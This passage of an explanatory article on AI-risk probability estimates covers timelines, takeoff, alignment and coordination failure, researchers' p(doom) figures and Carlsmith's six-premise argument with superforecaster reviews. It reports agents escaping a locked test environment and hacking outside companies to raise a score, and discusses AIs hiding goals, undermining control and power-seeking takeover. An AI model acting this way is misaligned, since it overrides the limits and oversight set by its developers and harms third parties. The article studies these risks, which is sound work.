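# Optimistic and pessimistic probability estimates in AI risk: timelines, takeoff, alignment failure and coordination failure

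## What the four probabilities measure

Forecasts of AI risk estimate how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe, and when. AI researchers, philosophers, company heads and professional forecasters have all made them. Most attention goes to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. People in the field informally call a person's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe their p(doom), short for "probability of doom". These estimates range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, even among people who read the same papers and use the same AI systems.

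A p(doom) estimate depends mostly on four separate judgements: when very capable AI arrives (timelines), how quickly it then improves (takeoff), whether it ends up with the wrong goals (alignment failure), and whether companies and governments fail to cooperate when it would help (coordination failure). Two people can therefore give the same estimate while disagreeing about all four.

### Credence and conditional probability

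Each of the four probabilities is a credence, a measure of how strongly a person believes something, because nobody can rerun history many times and count how often an event happens. If your credence in an event is 30%, you should be about as willing to bet on it as on drawing a red ball from an urn where 30 of the 100 balls are red.

It is hard to say exactly what such a number should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the example of a credence of 0.75 that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080, and asks why it shouldn't be 0.75001 or 0.7497. Some philosophers conclude that a credence can be a range. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI catastrophe, has the more basic objection that "numbers should come from numbers", as he wrote in 2008, and a gut feeling is not a number. The LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on "Don't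 use p(doom)"* sets out his objection but still favors a rough range over a word like "probably", because people mean different things by the word. That seems right, provided readers remember that the number doesn't show the reasoning behind it.

A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. In symbols,

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)}$$

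where the bar reads "given". Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the forecasting group AI Futures Project wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, supplied a clear case in July 2026, in the interview 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Given a verified deal between the US and China to slow AI down, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. Given the present race, he thinks it more likely than not that humans lose control of AI. Somebody who quoted only the 15% would make him an optimist, and somebody who quoted only the other figure would make him a pessimist. He holds both views at once.

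### Medians, means and two kinds of spread

A forecast of a date is a curve that puts some probability on each year. Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on existential risk, uses Kokotajlo's curve as his main example in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. The curve is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, the most likely single year, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median, the year by which he thinks arrival is as likely as not, is 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the probability, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

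The mean of a lopsided curve like this is later than the median because a few very late dates raise it. If a person gives any weight to "never", there is no mean date, so forecasters usually quote medians. Reports of a group's probabilities use both the mean and the median, which can differ greatly. If five people put the risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is about 22%, a figure none of them gave.

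That group also shows the spread between people's best guesses, while Kokotajlo's 80% interval shows how uncertain one person is. The size of one spread can't be inferred from the other. Five forecasters might all name 2035 as their median even though each is very uncertain and allows for anything from 2028 to 2080. On AI dates both spreads are wide. Ord compares forecasts that Kokotajlo and two other forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, made in 2023. Their medians are far apart, but their probability curves have the same shape and overlap heavily. He argues that lasting disagreement among informed people is a reason for each of them to spread their probability over a wide range of dates, and that part of the public dispute between "short" and "long" timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar curves.

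A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so a range around its probability takes more care to interpret. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give odds of 5–20% that the world adopts something like their proposed deal. The reader has to find out whether a range like that comes from one person who can't settle on a figure or from several people who have each settled on a different one.

### Timelines, takeoff, alignment failure, coordination failure

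Timelines are forecasts of when a stated AI capability will arrive, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at most work. AGI has no precise threshold, and Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountainside, where hikers can agree that they were below the cloud and later that they are above it, without agreeing on when they entered it. Some forecasters therefore choose a more precise milestone. The AI Futures Project uses the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, but this would not meet the milestone because the company still relied on human engineers.

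Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The research group METR, in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), keeps the two apart in this way: timelines end when AI outdoes human AI researchers, and takeoff is the time from there to superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at virtually everything. The usual reason to expect a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, which Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* explains as AI systems designing and building their own successors with little human input. "Fast" means months or less; "slow" means years or decades. If AI equalled the top experts one January and had left them far behind by autumn, that would be a fast takeoff. An economy that doubled in a year because companies were running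 billions of human-level AIs would not be a takeoff at all, however strange it felt to live in, since the AI itself would not be getting any smarter. (Usage is loose here. When Kokotajlo gives an even chance that takeoff will have happened by the end of 2028, he means the moment at which AI research becomes fully automatic, where others would say that takeoff begins.)

Alignment failure means that powerful AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, in ways that matter. A small failure came to light in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken out of a locked environment during a test of their hacking skills, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Nobody at OpenAI wanted this, but the agents did it to get a higher score, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).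 A terrorist who designs a pathogen with the help of an obedient AI may do far more harm, but that is misuse, which Grey and Segerie (2025) treat as a separate cause of risk in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. It is also misuse when an AI faithfully carries out its owner's plan to seize power.

Small alignment failures have already been documented, so a probability of "alignment failure" means little unless the forecaster specifies how severe the failure would be. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic if it affects around a tenth of the world's population but civilisation can recover, and existential if civilisation can't recover. Most of the disputed estimates are about existential risk.

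Coordination failure means that companies or governments fail to slow down, share safety work or agree on limits, even though most of them would be better off if all did. Axios likens the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma. Each company would rather see everyone slow down than everyone race, but each gains by racing whatever the others do, so they all race. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies described that pressure in a July 2026 open letter, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to help build the tools for a coordinated slowdown, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

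A clear case of coordination failure would be two companies that both have evidence their next model is unsafe and would both accept a joint halt, but keep training because neither can check on the other. A government that refuses to slow down because it thinks the danger is imaginary is a different case. The Internet Governance Project, which published *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), disputes the idea that self-improving software leads to an all-powerful AI. A minister who agreed and let development continue might be badly wrong about the technology, but wouldn't be in a prisoner's dilemma. Real statements can be hard to classify. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports the US Treasury's answer to calls for a slowdown: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This describes a prisoner's dilemma only if Washington and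 Beijing would each prefer a joint pause to a race.

### How each estimate depends on the others

Short timelines leave fewer years for alignment research and for building institutions. A fast takeoff instead shortens the time between the first sign of trouble and the point at which people can no longer correct it. Kokotajlo gives several reasons why a few months would not be enough. An AI that understands its situation might hide its real goals until it no longer needs to, so developers can't simply test, patch and move on. They may have to halt and redo training runs more than once on the way to superintelligence, and these delays add up. Safety measures also take time.

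Kokotajlo partly accepts the reply that the same AIs that speed up everything else could also do alignment research, in enormous numbers and at great speed. He thinks a decade might be too short for human researchers alone, but that a vast workforce of AI researchers could plausibly solve the problem in a few years if those AIs were honest. The value of extra time therefore depends on when it comes. One commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes used to think slowing down was pointless, because a year's pause in 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2, would have changed nothing. After watching AI agents speed up the best alignment researchers, the commentator now thinks an extra six months might decide the outcome.

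Coordination can lengthen both periods. OpenAI supports an international body because slowing development when needed would, it argues, let safety and alignment work keep pace, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario setting out the deal Kokotajlo's team proposes, the US and China ban rapid self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. But a deal that collapses could leave the world worse off than no deal. Companies would have kept building data centres in the meantime, and Kokotajlo reckons that a race resumed with ten or a hundred times the computing power would go faster than the one the deal had stopped. His plan therefore has both sides destroy the new data centres if the agreement breaks down.

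Influence also runs the other way. A fast takeoff makes agreement harder, because a six-month lead could become overwhelming and nobody wants to be behind. A visible alignment failure may make agreement easier. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its own training and its chief executive, Sam Altman, began to talk about pacing development. Alignment problems can also delay timelines. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters thinks it plausible that unreliable behaviour, more than lack of skill, will hold up the Automated Coder.

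The probability of alignment failure therefore depends on the timeline, the speed of takeoff and whether coordination succeeds. For example, a person may give one probability for a fast takeoff in 2028 with no agreement in place and another for a slow takeoff in 2045 under a working treaty. Estimating the four quantities separately and multiplying them as if they were independent will give the wrong answer. A later date also changes more than the amount of time available. Ord points out that by 2035 the leading companies, the governments and the technology may all be different, and China may be ahead on chips.

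### Optimists and pessimists

In this field, an optimistic estimate implies lower risk and a pessimistic one implies higher risk. Neither word describes how powerful a person expects AI to be. Ord notes that the people most excited about AI and the people most afraid of it both talk a lot about short timelines. One OpenAI employee who signed the July letter looks forward to "a thousand beautiful futures" shared with superintelligent machines, and wants the option of a slowdown to reduce the chance of missing them. The Internet Governance Project is optimistic about risk because it doesn't believe AI will become that powerful.

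The labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic" fit single estimates better than they fit people. Kokotajlo is optimistic about the technical problem of alignment, which he believes is probably solvable with enough time, but he also believes we won't get that time.

### The event, the period and the human response

To compare two estimates, readers need to know what event each one is about. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several meanings of the term, including that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and that we die shortly after AGI arrives, given that it does. Other people count an AI takeover that leaves humans alive. One commenter on the LessWrong post describes people who answer "45%" when they put extinction at 20% and takeover at 50%. A listener who assumes that doom means extinction will think they consider it more than twice as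 likely as they do. Forecast dates can be misread in the same way. Kokotajlo's median of 2030 was for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything, and his 2028 is for the automation of AI research. Anyone who took both as dates for "AGI" would think he had moved his forecast by two years, when his group's dates had become only slightly earlier.

The period an estimate covers matters just as much. Someone who thinks that today's language models will never reach AGI but that AGI will be very hard to align can consistently give a low risk before 2030 and a high one before 2100.

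When people give these probabilities, the assumption they most often leave out is how humans will respond. The LessWrong post recommends at least separating the risk "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques" from the risk all things considered. A commenter objects that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, so the first number may be much too high as a forecast. That may be true, but the two numbers measure different things, and quoting one as the other is misleading. In 2026 the AI Futures Project found that it had never made clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing development. Its documents implied that they did, but some of its forecasters had been assuming that they didn't. Its forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a reader who expects governments to intervene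 should expect later dates than the published ones.

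## Overall risk figures given by individual researchers

Public estimates of the overall risk from AI range from 99.99% to LeCun's "zero concerns". The people below appear often in press coverage of the subject. Most of the figures have no stated time period.

| Person | Figure | Event | Period or condition | Date of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | "doom", undefined | none reported | undated |
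| Eliezer Yudkowsky | over 95% | human extinction | none reported | undated |
| Dan Hendrycks | over 80% | human extinction | none reported | undated |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | more likely than not | humans lose control of AI | if the present race continues | July 2026 |
| Buck Shlegeris | about 35% | AI takeover | ten years | 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none reported | 2025 |
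| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | none reported | August 2026 |
| Evan Hubinger | over 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | September 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | AI takeover | one year | November 2026 |
| David Dalrymple | 5% | "doom", undefined | none reported | July 2026 |
| Yann LeCun | no number; "zero concerns" | human extinction | none reported | October 2026 |

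The highest figures are the hardest to interpret. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, does not date the 99.99% estimate from Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, or say what he meant by "doom". The figures for Yudkowsky and for Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, come from an undated list in Shendruk (2026), *Stop trusting the extinction math*. Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction, but the people on the list may have meant something broader.

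Yudkowsky's best-known argument is also conditional. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone if anybody built it. Someone who was 98% sure of this but saw only an even chance of anybody building it this century would put the overall risk at 49%. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) mark the book's first anniversary in a piece with the same title. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio praised the book, but that does not necessarily mean he shares Yudkowsky's confidence in its argument.

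Figures also change from list to list. In September 2026, Scribner put Elon Musk's estimate at around 20%, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gave it as "as high as 20%", and Shendruk gave 10–30%. Both Scribner and Shendruk give 10–25% for Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes less severe than extinction.

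Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, and LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disagree about how dangerous AI is, but both regard probability estimates as guesses. Scribner quotes Hinton telling CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just giving you their gut feeling". LeCun calls any figure a wild guess, though he has said that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That comparison can't be converted to a number without knowing how likely he thinks nuclear war is. Forlini (2026) attributes the phrase "zero concerns" to him in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

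In *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dalrymple, a safety researcher known as davidad, argues that global agreement on safe AI use is no longer plausible. He has nevertheless become more optimistic about the outcome. He now thinks the crucial question is whether well-aligned AI systems can recognise shared ideas of what is good and band together in defence. His 5% estimate therefore depends on AI systems doing work that Kokotajlo, who estimates 15% given a deal, would assign partly to governments.

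### The September 2026 episode

Most people outside the field first heard such numbers in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. In a post on X that drew more than 110 million views, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A third researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that concern generally rises with seniority, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

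Hubinger's 10% figure concerns future AI systems. The British radio station Gaydio reported him as saying that "the risk from present models is low" and that he was worried about superintelligence arising when AI builds smarter versions of itself. The 10% is therefore a forecast about timelines and takeoff as well as alignment. Someone who expects self-improvement to stall could share all of Hubinger's views on alignment and still give a much lower estimate.

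Coxon's post covered the period to the end of the decade, a little over three years away, and gave no probability. Hubinger's gave a probability over ten years. Some reporters merged the two. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date and attributes both to Coxon, although the article gives Hubinger's ten years correctly. Shendruk quotes Hubinger accurately but a few lines later presents the quote as a forecast for 2030. Axios opened its report by saying that AI could destroy humans "this decade". Other outlets, including Tom's Hardware in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026), reported the forecasts correctly.

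In a news programme carried by the American public broadcaster TPT, the reporter Amrith Ramkumar also changed "I" to "we", paraphrasing Hubinger as saying "we think" the chance is above 10%. Hubinger had written "we" about the belief that AI could kill everyone, but "I personally" about the number, and his colleagues might have given a very different one, such as 2% or 60%.

### Christiano's changing figures

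Paul Christiano puts the risk of an irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, "all things considered". He gives these figures in a footnote to Christiano (2026), *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, where he calls them a way of stating his beliefs and says he has no model that would make them precise or stable. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its safety committee on 9 September, having earlier led alignment research at OpenAI and safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He gives two reasons for alarm. He thinks that once AI fully automates AI research, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made in nearly a decade. He also says that developers train AI agents to collect as much reward as they can, which may teach the agents to undermine human control and hide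 the evidence.

Christiano gave higher estimates two months later, in November lectures in Toronto reported in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals are in control, and a person would have no more hope of stopping them than of stopping the US military. If development goes as fast as possible, he said, a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". He also gave "maybe 20 percent" for a broader outcome within one year, in which AI misalignment leaves his listeners dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. A few days later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers took no precautions that would slow them down.

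Christiano's "more like 10%" for the coming year doesn't necessarily mean that he had raised his estimate from 4%. Four per cent is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%, so a person who thinks in ratios could hold the September view and still say "more like 10%". The three-year figures are better evidence of a change. If Christiano still put the overall risk at 15% and the risk at full speed at 50%, he could give full speed no more than a 30% chance, even if every slower path carried no risk. But he told the Toronto audience that the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even if governments slowed development sharply. His overall estimate has probably risen since September, though he has not published a new three-year figure to replace the 15%.

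The press again simplified Christiano's remarks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes the podcast remark accurately, but the headline presents a comparison as an estimate. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, changes the period for the even odds from three years to "the next year or so", and the opening sentence omits the condition about speed. According to Wells's subheading, AI will probably kill most of us, but Christiano gave even odds of a takeover at full speed and called it "reasonably likely" that many people would die if one happened.

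### Converting between periods and events

Two figures for different periods can be compared only with an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. The simplest assumption is a constant rate. If the risk over $t$ years is $p$, the risk over $T$ years is then

$$1-(1-p)^{T/t}$$

because humanity has to get through $T/t$ periods in a row. The formula gives a measure of the September misreporting. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year. A 10% risk by the start of 2030, which was 3.3 years away, is about 3% a year, and would come to 27% over ten years. Changing the date without changing the percentage tripled the danger.

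Over longer periods the assumption matters more. A risk of 10% per decade, held constant from 2026 to 2100, compounds to

$$1-0.9^{7.4}\approx 0.54$$

so "10% within a decade" and "54% by 2100" could be the same opinion. Few forecasters would hold the rate constant for so long, however. Someone who thinks the danger lies mainly in the first few years of superintelligence will expect it to fall afterwards, since by then humans will either have lost control or have worked out how to keep it. If the risk starts at 10% in the first decade and halves in each one after that, the total by 2100 is only about 19%. Christiano's September figures have the rate rising at first: 4% in the first year and 15% over three imply about 6% in each of the second and third.

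Converting between events takes a conditional probability. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt both work at Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned. Shlegeris puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. Greenblatt thinks human extinction is about 25% likely if a takeover happens, and Shlegeris has said he mostly agrees. Together these give

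$$0.35 \times 0.25 \approx 0.09$$

or about 9% for a takeover within ten years that leads to extinction. Greenblatt's 25% covers the 300 years after the takeover, so the chance that everyone is dead within ten years would be lower still. He also expects about half the people now alive to die if AI takes over, averaging over the ways it could go. On these numbers a person alive today has roughly a 17% chance of being killed by an AI takeover that begins within ten years, nearly twice the figure for extinction.

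Shlegeris's 35% and Hubinger's "over 10%" are close once both are converted to probabilities of extinction. Christiano's 15% over three years is close to them too, since at a constant rate it becomes 42% over ten years, and applying Greenblatt's 25% gives a little over 10% for extinction. The three researchers may therefore hold similar views, although their original figures look very different. But Hubinger could also think takeover is fairly unlikely but almost always fatal, in which case he and Shlegeris would roughly agree on the probability of extinction while disagreeing about how likely takeover is and how often it would be fatal. The match is no evidence that 10% is right, because all three work on AI safety and draw on much the same arguments.

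When Shlegeris asked Greenblatt for his p(doom) on Redwood Research's podcast, Greenblatt first said that the answer would depend on how the event was defined. In August 2026 he put the chance of some form of AI takeover by 2040 at roughly 35–40%, according to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026). Shlegeris gave almost the same percentage for a period several years shorter, so Greenblatt is slightly more optimistic.

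### What a lone figure tells a reader

A single percentage can convey roughly how serious its author thinks the problem is. Hubinger's post, for example, showed that a person with inside knowledge of a leading company thinks the chance of extinction within ten years is far above one in a million. Such figures are too imprecise to treat 10% and 12% as different opinions, or to read anything into the decimals of 99.99%. Taken literally, Yampolskiy's 99.99% implies a 1 in 10,000 chance that humanity survives, while a figure of 95% implies a 1 in 20 chance, which is 500 times higher. But it would be hard to name an observation that could distinguish the two estimates, and both would justify the same drastic measures.

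Hubinger's figure of ">10%" does not include the reasons behind it, so a reader who wants to argue with him cannot tell where to begin. Two people could also both say 10% for different reasons, and the same news could then move their estimates in opposite directions. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that people treat a percentage from someone with the title "alignment science lead" as an expert measurement, though nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

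The people who give these figures are also an unusual group. Most people who choose to work on AI safety thought the danger was serious before they started. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible has little reason to work out a percentage; LeCun's row in the table, for example, has no number. Both effects make a list of published estimates more pessimistic than AI researchers as a whole are likely to be.

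It is harder to tell whether employees of AI companies overstate or understate the risk. Coxon claims that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and admit to fear in private, which would make the published figures too low. Axios notes that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would protect them from competitors. Hubinger posted his figure weeks before a share sale that could have valued Anthropic at $2 trillion. The timing fits the critics' account, but an employee trying to impress investors would be unlikely to volunteer that the company has no plan for controlling its main product. Coxon's account seems more plausible for the researchers in this episode, since Coxon gave up a job to give it and Marks, who stayed, said much the same about senior staff.

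## Arguments split into steps with a probability on each

The prediction that AI will destroy humanity depends on several more specific claims, for example that someone will build dangerous systems and that nobody will stop them in time. One way to estimate the risk is to list these claims in order, put a probability on each and multiply the probabilities. The result is no more reliable than the individual guesses, but critics can see which guess to dispute. The best-known estimate of this kind is in Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked.

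### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These AI systems beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from having power over people. Power is useful for almost any goal, so an APS system whose goals differed from its designers' would have a reason to seek power and to resist anybody who got in the way, unlike a passive hazard such as nuclear contamination.

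The six premises describe the world by 2070. Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive enough to release (40%).
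4. Some released systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying gives

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit all six premises.

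Carlsmith doubts the second premise a little because collections of specialised systems might do most of the valuable work. He found the third hard to judge. Developers might remove most power-seeking by training against whatever they can see of it, and ordinary testing should catch many problems. But a system might behave well only until its release, or a company might release one it knew to be risky because its rivals were about to do the same. The fourth premise depends partly on how people react to warning shots, smaller failures that reveal the danger while there is still time to act. He expects plenty of these but is pessimistic about international cooperation, given the record on climate change. On the fifth, he notes that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the end of human control. He says he thought little about the sixth.

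*AI Probability Trees*, a summary of the report, breaks down the other 95%. There is a 35% chance that APS systems aren't feasible by 2070, a 13% chance that they are but nobody has a strong reason to build them, and a 31% chance that safe systems aren't much harder to build than dangerous ones. In about 15% of cases, alignment is hard, but people keep the damage below a trillion dollars or recover from it. More than a third of Carlsmith's 95% therefore depends on the 2070 cutoff, and if APS systems arrived in 2071, the danger would only have been postponed.

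Carlsmith asks readers to treat these numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without revising the probabilities of the six premises.

Someone who now considers APS systems by 2070 certain but keeps the other five figures gets about 8%. The other figures should probably change too. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty allowed for up to 50 years of research, and many forecasters now expect such systems much sooner.

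### Reviewers and superforecasters

Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review the report and give their own probabilities. Twelve sets of answers are public, with overall estimates from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021) gave one of the lower estimates in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, and the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a high one. Nate Soares (2021), who later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave the highest in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

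Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for a review by superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. The superforecasters first answered alone, then debated on a shared platform and made their final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

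| Premise | Superforecasters (median) | Aschenbrenner | Carlsmith (2021) | Lifland | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 80% | 25% | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 90% | 80% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 58% | 40% | 40% | 75% | 90% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 25% | 65% | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 5% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 95% |
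| 6. Existential catastrophe | 40% | 50% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Product of the six | 0.2% | 0.5% | 5% | 30% | 69% |
| Overall estimate | 1% | 0.5% | 5% | 30% | over 77% |

The superforecasters think dangerous systems are quite likely but that people will almost certainly contain them. They are more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first half of the argument. Their medians imply a 42% chance that the first three premises are all true, compared with 21% from his figures. But given those three premises, they put the chance of catastrophe at only 0.5%, while he puts it at 25%.

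The gap on the sixth premise may be more about ethics than forecasting. Carlsmith thinks that whether a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question, so he was less inclined to defer to the superforecasters on it. But replacing their 40% with his 95% raises the product of their estimates only from 0.2% to 0.5%, so most of the disagreement is over the other premises.

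Carlsmith moved only a little towards the superforecasters' view. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust them on questions decades ahead, and he had already expected many thoughtful people to give lower numbers than his. But he reasoned that high numbers from them would have made him more confident, so their low numbers should make him somewhat less confident. Some of their answers also seem hard to reconcile. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, half their figure for APS systems. The two definitions differ, but Carlsmith is not sure they differ enough to explain the gap.

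#### Why the medians don't multiply to 1%

The superforecasters' medians for the individual steps multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall estimate was 1%. This may be partly because multiplying medians can give a different result from taking the median of each person's product. Suppose three people answer two questions. Ann says 80% and 10%, Bob says 10% and 80%, and Cat says 10% and 10%. The median answer to each question is 10%, which leaves out both 80% answers, and the medians multiply to 1%. But the three people's own products are 8%, 8% and 1%, which have a median of 8%.

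The product of the medians can also be higher than the median overall estimate. In the first round, when 21 superforecasters answered alone, their median probabilities for the steps multiplied to 0.9%, while their median overall estimate was 0.3%. The product of a group's medians is therefore a poor guide to what its members think.

Some superforecasters also gave overall estimates that they can't have got by multiplying their answers. One AI expert in the first round gave six answers that multiply to 0.4%, but put the overall risk at 15%. That person may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't fit the premises, or may have found 0.4% too low to believe. The published individual answers come from before the group discussion, so we can't tell from them how much each cause contributed to the final gap.

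#### The premise that divides people most

People disagree most about the fifth premise, disempowerment. In the first round, the middle half of the superforecasters' answers ran from 1% to about 30%, a thirtyfold spread. The spread was about tenfold for trillion-dollar damage and less than twofold for alignment difficulty. Ratios are the right measure because the method multiplies the premises' probabilities together. Raising one premise from 5% to 40% makes the total eight times larger, while raising it from 80% to 90% increases the total by only an eighth. Ten of the twelve reviewers put disempowerment between 20% and 95%, and the other two put it below 1%.

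One reviewer, the philosopher David Thorstad, also gave only 0.1% for alignment difficulty, which helps explain the overall estimate of 0.00002%. Thorstad wanted a better argument for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all seek power because it helps them achieve those goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) develops this objection, arguing that the case for existential risk depends on a strong version of the idea, which neither the leading informal defences nor the mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish. If that is correct, Carlsmith's third premise loses much of its support. But a failed argument for a claim is not evidence that the claim is false, so this objection alone could hardly justify a figure as low as 0.1%.

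### Aschenbrenner's case for a low estimate

Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's figures for incentives, alignment difficulty and trillion-dollar damage. His total is ten times lower because of the other three premises.

Timelines were the biggest single factor. Aschenbrenner thought in July 2021 that long-range strategic planning would be much harder to achieve than human-level language ability, so APS systems would come well after other very capable AI. He expected people to have more experience and better tools for alignment by then. If his other figures stayed the same, his estimate would rise to 1.3% with Carlsmith's timelines, and to about 2% if APS systems were certain by 2070.

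Aschenbrenner's second reason was that people could correct a misaligned system after its release. Other powerful AIs, companies and governments would keep it in check, much as rival countries restrain each other. People could use narrow cyber-defence AIs to counter its hacking, or bomb the data centres it ran on. He also thought society was usually too cautious about new technology, citing the decision to halt a Covid vaccine over very rare side effects while a new variant was spreading. A takeover would therefore need either a sudden leap in ability or many AIs deceiving people in the same way for years, and he found both unlikely.

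Carlsmith replied that competition among AIs might not protect humans. People fight each other constantly and no single person rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in what happens to them. The AIs wouldn't need to conspire, because if nobody knows how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. This reply seems right about competition between AIs, but it leaves open how long humans could defend themselves with weaker tools and control of the hardware. Carlsmith sees such measures as a temporary fix at best.

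Aschenbrenner's third reason concerned the sixth premise. He argued that if people let an AI take over, it would probably be because its goals were only slightly wrong. Such an AI might pursue economic growth and neglect opera, for example, which he thought would be no worse than what society does now. He also thought an AI's values might be better than ours. Carlsmith expects that in most takeovers people would have wanted to stop the AI and failed. He also expects that even a goal close to ours could produce a terrible world if a powerful enough system pursued it.

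Aschenbrenner may have counted some of this optimism twice. His 20% probability of disempowerment already left out most of the mild cases, and he then halved the total for the chance that disempowerment would not be catastrophic. Without the halving, his estimate would be about 1%.

### The multiple stage fallacy

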